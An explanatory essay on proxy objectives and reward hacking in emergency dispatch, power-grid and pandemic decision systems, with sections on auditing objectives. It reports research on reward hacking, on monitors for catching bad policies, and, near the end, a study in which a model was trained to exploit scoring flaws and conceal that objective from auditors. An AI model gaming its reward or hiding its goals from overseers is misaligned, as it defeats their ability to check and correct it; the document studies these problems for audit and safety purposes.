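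Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formally define what goes wrong when software optimises a proxy. They start from a base policy, an existing way of choosing actions, such as current practice. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. The definition fits how people pick proxies, since it requires the correlation only in situations and actions they have already observed.

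Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy:

adjusted score = average proxy score − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy score under the base policy, r is the correlation, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the mix of outcomes has moved. To calculate χ², square each outcome's new share, divide by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. Because of the division, an outcome that used to be rare becomes very expensive. In the dispatch centre, the penalty works like this:

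| Policy | Average points | Points after the penalty | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Ten slow calls in 100 now get a crew within the hour | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| One slow call in 100 now closes without a visit | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Every call closes without a visit | 2.00 | −2.66 | −5.00 |

Adjusting the points moves the last policy from first place to last. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that any policy with a higher adjusted score than the base policy must also have a higher true reward.

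The proof applies only to policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes produces, a limit that matters a great deal in emergencies. If nobody had ever closed a call without a visit, the points could have had any relation to real value in such cases, and the formula would give no guarantee. The theorem also compares two policies under the same conditions. In the storm, conditions changed and ordinary practice began to produce bad outcomes, so a rule that keeps software close to ordinary practice would not have helped.

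### London, October 1992

At 7 a.m. on October 26, 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched to a dispatch system meant to run without paper. According to South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the software proposed the nearest available ambulance for each incident. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could send it. Otherwise, a specialist called an allocator chose one.

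"Nearest available" meant nearest according to the computer's records, which were a proxy for the ambulances' real positions. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons in the vehicle, and a tracking system reported their position. Messages got lost in radio black spots and at shift changes, when every crew tried to log on at once. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned. Until that month, an error in a formula had also made the software miss every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

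The records had been unreliable for months, but allocators had worked beside radio operators, with paper copies, and had corrected them by hand. On October 26 managers took away the paper, separated the allocators from the radio operators, merged three divisions into one operation for all of London and told staff to keep voice contact to a minimum. The failure then built up in stages:

1. In the early morning there were few calls, and staff could still correct the records.
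2. As calls increased, the software lost track of more vehicles. It sent two ambulances to one incident, or a distant one when another was closer.
3. When a crew's status messages did not arrive in the expected order, the software put the incident back on the waiting list, although an ambulance had already gone. It also raised exception messages, which asked staff to sort out the discrepancy.
4. Exception messages that nobody dealt with generated further messages. The lists slowed the software and scrolled off the top of the screen.
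5. With fewer ambulances apparently free, the software had to search further away, which took longer.
6. Patients who were still waiting called again. There were too few call takers, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes.

A calculation shows why the change was so abrupt. Suppose staff can clear 60 exception messages an hour, and each message left over at the end of an hour generates one more in the next. At 50 new messages an hour, the queue stays empty. At 70, it grows to 10 after one hour, 30 after two, 70 after three and 310 after five. Without the extra messages, it would have reached only 50 after five hours. A system like this can seem to have spare capacity until shortly before it becomes unmanageable.

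The inquiry rejected managers' claim that exceptional demand was to blame. On each of the two days, the service carried fewer patients than its October average, and calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for repeats. Most of the surge consisted of repeat calls caused by London's dispatch system.

With accurate records, sending the nearest ambulance would probably have worked well enough, so the allocation rule was not the main fault. But the designers also had to specify what the software should do when a status message was missing, and in effect they had it treat a covered incident as an uncovered one. That was a specification failure, and it turned a common data error into more work for everyone. The inquiry concluded that, although some responses were slow, "overall the system did what it had been designed to do", and that the design had fatal flaws.

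Untested software, patchy training and an impossible timetable made things worse. The timetable was rushed partly because managers hoped the new system would help them meet another objective, the national response standards.

The system failed again on November 4, this time because of an ordinary software fault. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out, and after three weeks there was none left. Newspapers linked the October failure to patients' deaths, but the inquiry pointed out that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance had caused a death.

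### Texas, February 2021

Unlike London, Texas faced a real surge. During an Arctic storm, the ERCOT grid, which supplies most of the state, lost an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days, equal to nearly half of its record winter demand. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by staff of FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid.

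To avoid losing the whole grid, ERCOT ordered rotating blackouts in the early hours of February 15, which at their worst cut 20,000 megawatts. Local utilities chose which circuits to cut and spared those that served customers on a critical list, such as hospitals. Their objective was therefore to cut the required megawatts while keeping the power on for listed customers. The list was a proxy for the customers whose loss of power would do the most harm.

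Gas wells, compressors and processing plants often run on electricity, and much of Texas's electricity comes from gas. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) reports that most of the gas production and processing facilities its staff surveyed after the storm were not on the list or protected in any other way. So when a utility cut an ordinary-looking circuit, it sometimes cut power to a gas facility. Power stations then received less gas and generated less electricity, so the operator had to disconnect more customers.

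If each megawatt of cuts removes f megawatts of generation a few hours later, then closing a shortage of D megawatts takes cuts of D / (1 − f). A shortage of 10,000 megawatts requires cuts of 12,500 megawatts if f is 0.2, and 20,000 if f is 0.5. If f reaches 1, cutting power to customers no longer helps. This effect is hard to notice because the frequency recovers within seconds of a cut, while the gas runs short hours later.

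Nobody knows the true value of f in Texas. *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, from MMUA, an association of municipal utilities in Minnesota, explains that investigators couldn't measure the effect because so many critical gas facilities had never been identified. The incomplete list can't have started the crisis, because 60% of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble with fuel supply had already failed or reduced their output by February 14, before ERCOT cut anyone off. Wells and equipment had frozen, and ice and wind had brought down power lines. The omissions then deepened the shortage that the cold had caused. The state eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

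ERCOT hadn't expected its blackouts to affect the gas supply, although FERC notes that another cold front had caused simultaneous gas outages and blackouts in the same region in February 2011. In a milder shortage, gas facilities might lose power for an hour with little effect on generation, so a list of facilities protected from blackouts would seem adequate without them. The list became inadequate when cold weather reduced the gas supply and raised demand for power at the same time.

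Adding gas facilities to the protected list is an obvious fix, but it leaves other customers without power for more of the time. If demand is 70,000 megawatts, the system must cut 20,000, and protected circuits use 30,000, then the other 40,000 share the cuts and each customer has power half the time. If the protected circuits grow to 40,000, everyone else has power only a third of the time. Households that depend on electric heating may not survive that in severe cold, so protecting every important facility can endanger people.

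### A simulated pandemic

Software that learns by trial and error searches for clever ways to raise its score, which neither the London software nor the Texas utilities did. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied what happens as such software becomes more capable. Its networks were small even for 2022, but researchers still use its test cases.

One test case is a simulator of COVID-19 in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day the software receives test results, but not the true number of infections, and can raise, lower or keep the level of social restrictions, which has five stages. The proxy reward counts infections and the severity of restrictions. The true reward also counts political cost, which is high when the government imposes restrictions before the public can see a reason for them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward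 Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a version that gives infections a weight of 10, looser restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes 0.01. Political cost also has a weight of 10 in the true reward, so the proxy omits a term weighted as heavily as infections.

Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on the proxy. The larger ones imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Their proxy reward rose, but their true reward fell suddenly. The networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, but the larger ones followed a different strategy, so extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Giving the software more information about the epidemic, through more test results, also lowered the true reward slightly.

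We can say the larger networks did something wrong only if we accept the researchers' true reward. Many epidemiologists would call early restrictions, few patients in intensive care and a low average burden a success. Political cost is real, since people who see no danger may stop complying, but giving it a weight of 10 is a judgment call. Whether or not one shares this particular goal, the experiment shows that leaving a goal out of the objective can lead capable software to sacrifice it.

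The result also didn't hold for every proxy. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulators, including traffic, blood glucose control and a video game. Five lowered the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. A second pandemic proxy, which gave too little weight to health but left nothing out, caused no such harm.

They then asked whether a monitor could catch bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. For the pandemic task, they had 13 policies, six of them problematic. Two monitors that used the average difference in actions scored 45% and 60%, where guessing scores 50%. A third, which used the range of the differences, scored 88%, but only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, so an agency wouldn't know in advance which monitor to trust.

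### Repairs since 2022

Laidlaw and colleagues tried their penalty in the same simulator. Their base policy imitated strategies that real governments had used. These are the median true rewards, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy, best penalty | −10.24 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 |

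The penalty prevented the disaster, but it achieved only about a fifth of the improvement possible with the right reward. The theorem's measure of distance scored −10.68, and the best version used a different measure. Penalties on unusual daily decisions also prevented the disaster, but the resulting policies scored −12.20 and −12.29, no better than the base policy. A series of individually normal decisions can still lead to a very abnormal epidemic. Only penalties on the situations the policy reached produced a real improvement on the base policy.

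Choosing the penalty strength is also difficult in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for whichever strength gave the highest true reward, but an agency that could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy.

Liu and colleagues try to avoid this by training the policy to do as well as it can under the most damaging of all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and more consistent results when they varied the true reward. One version also shows which features of the reward the worst case depends on, which could help officials see what their proxy leaves out. That version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature missing from its list, as political cost is in the pandemic.

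The worst-case method still requires a correlation value, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. A low value makes the policy very cautious, and a high value makes it rely heavily on the proxy. They also had to exclude from their worst-case scores any simulated histories that entered situations the base policy had never produced. Those cases may be the most important for emergency planning, and Liu and colleagues call them an open problem.

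A different approach is to correct the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the flawed reward, show people its results beside those of a base policy, and ask which they prefer. A neural network then learns a correction to the reward from these preferences. The correction changes the reward little where the proxy already agreed with people's preferences. Where they disagreed, it tends to lower the reward for the bad outcome instead of raising it for the good one. They then repeat the cycle.

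The repaired rewards produced policies that beat the base policy in all four simulators tested, including the pandemic, and repairing a reward took fewer comparisons than learning one from scratch. But the people giving preferences were simulated, and their preferences came from the same true reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used for scoring. Each result averages only three training runs, and in the glucose simulator the repaired reward failed again when training ran longer. Real officials would have to compare whole 192-step simulated epidemics, and they might disagree about political cost as much as epidemiologists would.

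### When the objective is a written instruction

Some newer decision aids use language models, the software behind chatbots. A manager can give one its objective in plain words, such as "send help to the most seriously ill patient first". An objective written this way has an advantage over a formula because it can cover cases its author never listed. A model that reads free text may also detect that a caller's story doesn't fit any category.

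But the sentence doesn't specify how many moderately ill patients outweigh one critical patient, so that number has to be inferred from the model's choices. The right interpretation may also change in a disaster. Suppose a crew could raise the sickest patient's chance of survival by five percentage points by staying for 40 minutes, or raise four other patients' chances by 20 points each by spending ten minutes with each. On a quiet night, other crews can treat the four, so this crew should go to the sickest patient. When there is only one crew, treating the four saves 0.8 lives on average, compared with 0.05 for staying with the sickest. In mass-casualty triage, crews therefore move on from patients who are unlikely to survive. A model with the ordinary instruction would have to work out for itself that conditions had changed.

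The instruction is also only part of the model's objective, because developers have usually trained it to produce answers that score well on a learned model of human preferences. That score is itself a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on scores from a small preference model and used a larger one as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty, but rose to 16.9 with the best penalty.

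The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the tendency to exploit a flawed proxy inevitable. That seems too strong, given that four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm. The survey sorts the remedies into richer reward signals, limits on how far training can move the model, and evaluators that developers update along with the model. All of these apply during training, so an ambulance service that buys a finished model can't use them and must rely on the wording of the objective and its own tests.

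In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that advises people how soon to seek care. They wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances to get 960 responses. In cases that doctors considered emergencies, the service recommended something less urgent than emergency care 52% of the time. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when a relative in the story played down the symptoms. One possible explanation is that the model relied on how alarming a description sounded, which is a good proxy for danger except when a patient is deteriorating without dramatic symptoms.

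In a randomised study first released in 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what was wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they liked. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in 56% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 45%, which was no better than the comparison group. Participants using the models left out important details and didn't always pick out the right answer from the replies. Newer models would probably do better alone, but that wouldn't necessarily improve how people and models communicate.

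Both studies used invented patients, and neither tested anyone under the pressure of a disaster or asked a model to ration scarce crews. A trained dispatcher would probably give a model better information than Bean's volunteers did, though a dispatcher with 30 calls waiting might not. Simulated results can reveal faults that a service should check for before it relies on a model, but they can't establish how many patients would live or die if it did.

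### Four safeguards and their costs

A service can write a separate objective for surges, as American states did when they planned how to ration ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. An ambulance service might switch from meeting a response-time target to maximizing expected survivors once more than a certain number of calls are waiting. This makes the change in priorities explicit, so people can debate it beforehand. It also adds another trigger threshold, with its own false alarms and misses, and the software may switch back and forth if the number of waiting calls hovers around it. Setting a lower threshold for ending a surge than for declaring one reduces this switching. A manager who is about to miss a target may also be tempted to declare a surge to suspend it.

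Fallback rules specify what to do when the data or the software fails. In London, a rule might have treated any position older than five minutes as unknown and required an allocator to confirm it by radio. This would have slowed dispatch whenever the old position was correct, and radio channels can become overloaded too. After the October 1992 failure, the service went back to a half-manual method, which worked reasonably well for a week.

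Fallbacks become less reliable if nobody practises them, and harder to run as a service grows. London Ambulance Service's dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017, and staff had to record calls with pen and paper. By then the service received 1.6 million calls a year, or about 4,400 a day, roughly twice as many as in 1992. Its *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017) describes layered contingency plans, which often involve help from other ambulance services.

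Limits on how far a system can depart from a trusted policy protect against strange strategies, but they penalise unusual actions that a disaster requires as heavily as unusual mistakes. If the trusted policy takes some action in one situation out of 10,000, a system that takes it routinely receives the same penalty whether the action is reckless or necessary. The policy may also be trusted only because it worked in easy conditions. The wildfire software that contained nearly every fire in Palisades did little better than random tactics in the Pyrenees.

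The safeguard that services mention most often is handing decisions to people, but this can fail in a crisis because the software refers more decisions than people can review. Suppose ten dispatchers can each review 12 decisions an hour. On an ordinary day, the software makes 100 decisions an hour and refers the 10% that fall below its confidence threshold, so the dispatchers have ten to review. In a storm, it makes 300 an hour and half fall below the threshold. The dispatchers now receive 150 an hour and can review at most 120, so the queue grows by at least 30 every hour, and they also have more calls of their own to answer.

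More staff on call would help, but they would have to be paid on quiet nights too. A cheaper measure is to rank referred cases by urgency and decide in advance what happens to those that nobody reaches. London's system did neither with its exception messages. The inquiry found that the developers could have included lost messages and wrong positions in an automated test before the launch, but it saw no evidence that they had.

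## How can an objective be audited?

London's developers could have run an automated test of how the software responded to lost messages, but this would have checked only one part of its objective. An audit also has to cover the rest, from the written mission to outcomes for the people who wait longest. It has five steps, ordered roughly from least to most expensive.

| Step | What it needs | What it can show | What it misses |
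|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the documents | Policies, contracts, settings and code | Choices that nobody owns or has explained | Bad choices with good paperwork |
| 2. Vary the weights | A copy of the system that auditors can rerun | Which weights decide the action | Goals that the formula leaves out |
| 3. Infer implied weights | Many decisions, and estimates of who benefits | How strongly the system favours each group | Whether a value or a wrong estimate is the cause |
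| 4. Replay and simulate | Past incidents and a tested simulator | Behaviour in rare events | Anything missing from the simulator |
| 5. Measure outcomes by group | Results for real people, over enough cases | Who came to harm | Small groups, and people nobody followed up |

### Tracing the documents

The auditor lists every link from the mission to the metric, weights, thresholds and exemptions, and records who chose each one and why. At Tarnside Ambulance, the list might look like this:

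| Link | Who chose it | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Save lives and relieve suffering throughout the district | The board | The service's purpose |
| Count top-priority calls reached within eight minutes | The ministry | Speed matters in urgent cases |
| One urgent call is worth 100 kilometres of empty driving | An engineer at the supplier | None |
| A risk score of 30 puts a call in the top class | A manager | None |
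| Reports leave out addresses over 20 kilometres from a station | The ministry | Nobody can reach them in eight minutes |
| The crew-placement score leaves them out too | Nobody | None |

The auditor would flag the three links that lack a reason. The last is the most serious, because the ministry's reason applies to reporting, not to where crews should wait. The auditor also needs the settings of the live system, since documents go out of date. A quick check is to calculate the score by hand for a few cases and compare it with the software's output.

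The link from mission to metric is often the hardest to trace. Lee, Comes and colleagues (2022), in *Roadmap Towards Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience Management*, point out that crisis decisions are supposed to follow humanitarian principles such as impartiality, but that these principles have no formal version a model could use. Developers therefore build models that maximise efficiency for crisis managers and their organisations. "Impartial" could mean that every flooded household gets the same supplies, or that households with fewer resources get more. If the mission is to be impartial and the formula minimises cost per household, somebody has decided what "impartial" means in practice, perhaps without noticing.

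*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) reviews systems that learn by trial and error. Zhao asks developers to record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules nobody may break. Some developers now use language models to turn a manager's goals into a formula. Because fluent text can hide a disagreement, Zhao wants a record linking each person's statement to a term in the reward or a constraint, and linking that term or constraint to the system's behaviour.

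An objective can be fully documented and still be bad. New York's fire analysts stated openly that they used response time as a proxy, but the city couldn't learn from their documents how many deaths a closure would cause.

### Changing the weights

An auditor can next do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the weights and checking whether the recommended action changes. In the reservoir example, plan A caused an expected 0.5 deaths and $60 million of damage, plan B one death and $40 million, and plan C four deaths and $10 million. Plan C has the lowest total cost if a death is valued at less than $10 million, B if it is valued at between $10 million and $40 million, and A if it is valued at more than that. The software would therefore recommend C using FEMA's value of a statistical life from 2020, about $7.5 million, but would recommend B, with three fewer expected deaths, using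 the 2023 value of $12.5 million.

Zhao argues that researchers should treat this test as a primary analysis. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, the study has "discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner". This is an argument from a single-author narrative review, not an experimental result. A choice between two plans with nearly equal scores will always flip easily, but the plans can still differ greatly for the people living below the dam. At exactly $10 million per death, B and C have the same total cost but differ by three deaths.

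Converting weights into exchange rates helps auditors decide how far to vary them. The wildfire score valued a death in one region thirty times as highly as a death in another, so raising each weight by 10% would leave most of that gap in place. A better range spans the exchange rates that people who disagree about the goals would defend.

Testing different weights in a formula takes minutes. A learned system has to train again for every set of weights, and the wildfire software needed 150,000 simulated fires each time. Two training runs with identical weights can also produce different policies, so the auditor needs several runs per set to separate the effect of the weights from chance. Ten weights with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, so in practice auditors can only test a sample.

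Sensitivity analysis can also give false reassurance. At Tarnside, posting the spare crew in the town scores 9 points a week, and posting it in the valley scores at most 6, even with no penalty for driving. The town scores higher whatever the penalty, so an auditor could call the choice robust. But if the score counted expected survivors of cardiac arrest instead of calls reached in eight minutes, the valley would score higher on the assumptions used earlier. The auditor therefore has to try other metrics as well as other weights.

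### Working backwards from decisions

When a supplier keeps a formula secret, or a learned system has no readable formula, auditors can infer the weights from the system's choices. Suppose a system can raise the chance of survival by 2 percentage points for a patient in group A or by 6 points for a patient in group B. If it repeatedly chooses the patient in group A, it weights group A at least three times as heavily as group B. If it chooses group B when the gains are 1 point for A and 6 points for B, it weights group A at most six times as heavily, and more choices narrow the range further.

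Real decisions contain errors and affect several outcomes at once. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a statistical version of this reasoning for policies that rank people. In simplified form, a household's place in the ranking depends on:

priority = μ × (c + λ₁h + λ₂s + C) + error

Here c, h and s are the benefits to the household's consumption, its children's health and their schooling. The two λs give the value of health and schooling relative to consumption, and C is the value of helping a household regardless of measured benefit. μ is the weight on the household, which can vary with traits such as income or ethnicity.

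The analyst uses data from a randomised trial to estimate the benefits, with a machine-learning method called a causal forest to find which kinds of household gain more. The analyst then searches for the values of μ, λ and C that make the observed ranking most likely.

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families who sent their children to school and to the doctor. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, and the others waited until 2000. Among the 6,642 households in the analysis, the programme's poverty score ranked indigenous households about 47% higher than otherwise similar ones. But the money also raised indigenous households' consumption by more, so equal weights would have given them about four times the priority of similar households. The actual ranking was therefore consistent with weighting indigenous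 households 11.7% less, even though it placed them higher.

The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 19% less. The method was worse at estimating how much the government valued outcomes. Its best estimate for health implies that the government preferred children to be ill, although the data are also compatible with a small positive value for health.

The method would be hard to use on an ambulance service, because it needs experimental evidence on the people a policy rejects as well as those it selects. No service can withhold ambulances at random from patients who urgently need them. Auditors would have to rely on survival curves or on chance variation, such as which crew happened to be free, and both give less certain estimates.

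An auditor can also mistake a wrong estimate for a value. Suppose the system in the first example weights everyone equally but wrongly predicts that group A's patient will gain 7 points instead of 2. It chooses A because 7 is more than 6, and an auditor who knows the true gains concludes that it weights A at least three times as heavily. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers' mistaken beliefs can have this effect. Omitting a trait can also mislead the auditor, because if officials discriminate by race and the analysis leaves race out, the method may show a preference about income instead.

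With software, auditors can often separate the two explanations by repeating the calculation with the system's own predictions. If the apparent favouritism disappears, the predictions are wrong. If it remains, the cause is a weight or constraint that the auditor hasn't found, such as a rule about crews near the end of a shift. For the organ-failure score that overstated Black patients' risk of death, this test would identify the predictions as the cause. The patient loses the ventilator whether the score or the rationing rule is at fault, but the hospital has to know which one to correct.

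### What a language model would trade

A language model has no list of weights on people, so researchers infer them by asking it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, because models can favour whichever comes first. From the answers they estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it, with some random variation. For outcomes that involved N lives in a given country, they fitted the curve:

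U = a ln(N) + b

They could then calculate how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, assigned about the same utility to ten American lives as to one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. If asked directly, the model may deny any such preference.

The curve can turn a mild tendency into a large ratio. Suppose that a is 0.3 for both countries and that each utility varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 (both figures are invented). A ratio of ten to one requires a utility gap of 0.3 × ln(10), or 0.69. With equal numbers of lives, the model would choose the Japanese option 69% of the time and the American option 31% of the time. That is still a bias, but the ratio is so large mainly because the model's answers hardly depend on the number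 of lives.

Other critics have objected to the forced choice, which gave the models no way to answer that the lives count equally. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that surveys of models' values depend heavily on how researchers design the questions, and that forced choices can create preferences that a model wouldn't otherwise express. The wording is also a problem, because Mazeika and colleagues presented each option as an observation and asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred. A model might therefore respond to what the observation suggests about a country instead of to the value of the lives.

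The largest models answered consistently, with fewer than 1% of sampled triples containing a contradiction such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. But consistent answers to a survey don't necessarily predict decisions at work. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60% of the time.

An ambulance service would learn more by testing a model on the job it will do. It could take 1,000 call transcripts, change only the caller's nationality or neighbourhood, and count how often the recommended priority changes. The result would apply only to that model and that set of instructions, so the service would have to repeat the test after each update.

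Such tests are weaker when a model has learned to conceal its objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in 2025 by training a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to hide that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its training data and internal workings found the objective, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

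A dispatch centre that rents a language model usually has no more access than the team that failed, so it relies on the supplier's checks. Four teams are a small sample, and the task was in some ways easier than a real audit because the researchers had planted an objective. In a real audit there may be no hidden objective, and failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists.

### A simulator for Rieti

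Auditors can replay past incidents to see what a system would have done with real calls. But if the system sends a different crew to the first call of the night than the one that actually went, different crews are free for the second, and the historical record no longer applies. Auditors therefore need a simulator to work out what happens next.

De Santis, Iannazzo and colleagues (2026), in *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment*, built one for the Italian city of Rieti and its mountainous province, which have about 150,000 residents and 13 ambulances. A discrete event simulation keeps a list of timed events, such as a call arriving or a crew leaving hospital, and jumps from each event to the next. The simulator has four main parts:

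- Calls: De Santis and colleagues divided the province into five zones and the day into four periods, and measured how often calls came in during 2023. The simulator draws a time for the next call and then picks a place within the zone, favouring places with more past calls.
- Journeys: a routing service estimates the driving time, and a factor based on past journeys corrects it. For urgent weekday calls outside rush hour the factor is 0.865, so a 20-minute route takes about 17 minutes.
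- Tasks: the simulator draws the time for the phone assessment, crew preparation, treatment and waiting at hospital from past records.
- Hospitals: the ambulance goes to the nearest hospital that can treat the patient's condition, even if another is closer.

Many simulators leave out some of these delays. De Santis and colleagues cite a review that found 78% of studies ignored preparation time and 66% either ignored the phone assessment or assumed it took no time. Ambulances in such models arrive too soon, which makes almost any plan look better than it is.

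To validate the simulator, De Santis and colleagues ran a simulated year 30 times and compared the results with the real 2023. They then tested eight changes, one of which moved an ambulance from the Rieti base to the city's fire station. These are the results for urgent calls:

| Reached within | Real, 2023 | Simulated, current bases | Simulated, one ambulance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17.0% | 21.9% | 27.1% |
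| 20 minutes | 61.6% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| 30 minutes | 86.4% | 86.0% | 86.6% |
| 60 minutes | 99.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

The simulator is accurate for long waits but overestimates how often ambulances arrive quickly. De Santis and colleagues consider errors of about five percentage points acceptable, but only one of the eight changes, an extra round-the-clock ambulance at the fire station, moved 20-minute coverage by more than that. An error cancels out of a comparison if it affects both versions equally, but it may not cancel if it comes from journeys around Rieti, where the ambulance moves. The published confidence intervals don't settle this because they measure only the random variation between runs. More runs would narrow them without making the simulator more accurate.

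The validation also used the same 2023 calls that supplied the simulator's call rates, journeys and delays. A harder test would be to build the simulator from one year's data and predict the next, preferably after a base had moved. Outsiders can inspect the simulator's code but not the call data, so they can't repeat the validation.

Even so, the simulation shows a trade-off that a service would miss if it looked only at its 20-minute target. With about 10,400 urgent calls a year, moving the ambulance gets help to roughly 210 more patients within 20 minutes, but it also raises the number who wait more than an hour from about 89 to 122. De Santis and colleagues describe the effects as mixed.

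### Inventing a surge

All eight reported changes add, move or cut back ambulances while calls continue to arrive at the 2023 rate of about 33 a day, so none of them tests a surge in demand. If each call occupied an ambulance for an hour and a half (an invented figure), about two of the 13 ambulances would be busy on average.

A test surge has to change several conditions at once, because a storm may block roads and fill hospitals as well as increase the number of calls. If calls triple and nothing else changes, about six ambulances are busy on average, and the system seems to have plenty of spare capacity. If each call also takes twice as long, more than 12 are busy on average, and patients must queue whenever a few extra calls arrive together. An auditor should keep increasing the surge until the system fails, to find out how it fails and which patients wait.

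The simulator would need other changes too. De Santis and colleagues divided the province into 446 squares and excluded the 174 that had no calls in 2023. In the simulator, nobody in those squares ever needs an ambulance, even if a landslide hits a village there. The simulator also has no rule for reassigning a crew from a minor case to a serious one, which dispatchers might want to do in a disaster.

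### When is a decision correct?

The result of a simulated test also depends on who defines the right answer. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AI framework made correct decisions 88% of the time, compared with 63% for human operators.

Each test had five questions. Three showed a tweet and a picture from a 2017 disaster and asked whether they were informative, what kind of humanitarian issue they showed, and how severe the damage was. The other two asked about damage in satellite and drone images. An answer counted as correct if it matched the label in the dataset. Nobody in the study decided where to send a crew, and the score didn't include effects on victims.

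Some of the labels were also inconsistent. To simplify training, Dcruz and colleagues merged several categories, so that minor damage counted as "major damage" in a satellite image but as "no damage" in a drone image. The AI had learned these conventions from tens of thousands of labelled images, while the people had a short practice session. The people also didn't see the confidence scores that image and text classifiers gave the AI. Only 12 of the 61 participants worked in disaster management, and the others were volunteers and victims, recruited mostly through social media and personal contacts.

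A simple program that always took the classifiers' top answer was correct 82% of the time, so the classifiers account for about 19 points of the 25-percentage-point gap between the AI and the people. The structured framework accounts for the other six.

Dcruz and colleagues also claim that the framework was 60.94% more stable than the simple program, based on standard deviations of 0.15 for the framework and 0.384 for the program. But 0.384 is the standard deviation of individual right-or-wrong answers when 82% are right. The same calculation gives 0.325 for the framework if 88% of its answers are right. The reported 0.15 therefore probably describes averages over many answers, which vary less than individual answers. If individual answers were compared for both, the improvement would be about 15%.

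The study shows that software can learn to reproduce the image labels in a dataset, which could help a control room sort thousands of pictures. To show that software makes better decisions than people, researchers would have to give both the same information and compare what happened to the victims each tried to help.

### Counting outcomes by group

For that reason, an audit has to continue after a system enters service. Serious errors such as under-triage are rare, so a disaggregated audit needs many calls to find a difference between groups, such as districts or speakers of different languages. To compare a rate of p₁ in one group with p₂ in another, the number needed in each group is roughly:

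n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. To detect a rise in under-triage from 1% to 1.5%, n must be about 7,700 calls per group.

Small agencies can't collect that many calls. The smallest zone in the Rieti data, Sant'Elpidio, had 584 calls in 2023 and would need 13 years. Comparing it with a much larger area whose rate is known to be 1% would reduce the requirement to about 3,500 calls. That would still take six years, and the service may have replaced the software by then. A single year of data would probably reveal a problem only if the zone's rate had more than doubled. Zhao warns that an uncertain result showing no gap isn't evidence of equal treatment. The agency should publish the range of differences consistent with its data, which would be wide for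 Sant'Elpidio.

Agencies that use the same software can work around this by combining their data, if they define under-triage in the same way. They can also measure waits, which are more common than serious errors. If waits have a standard deviation of ten minutes, detecting a two-minute difference takes about 390 calls per group, which Sant'Elpidio receives in eight months. Waits are only a proxy, but people in a zone who wait longer every year can reasonably complain, even if nobody can prove that the delays caused a death.

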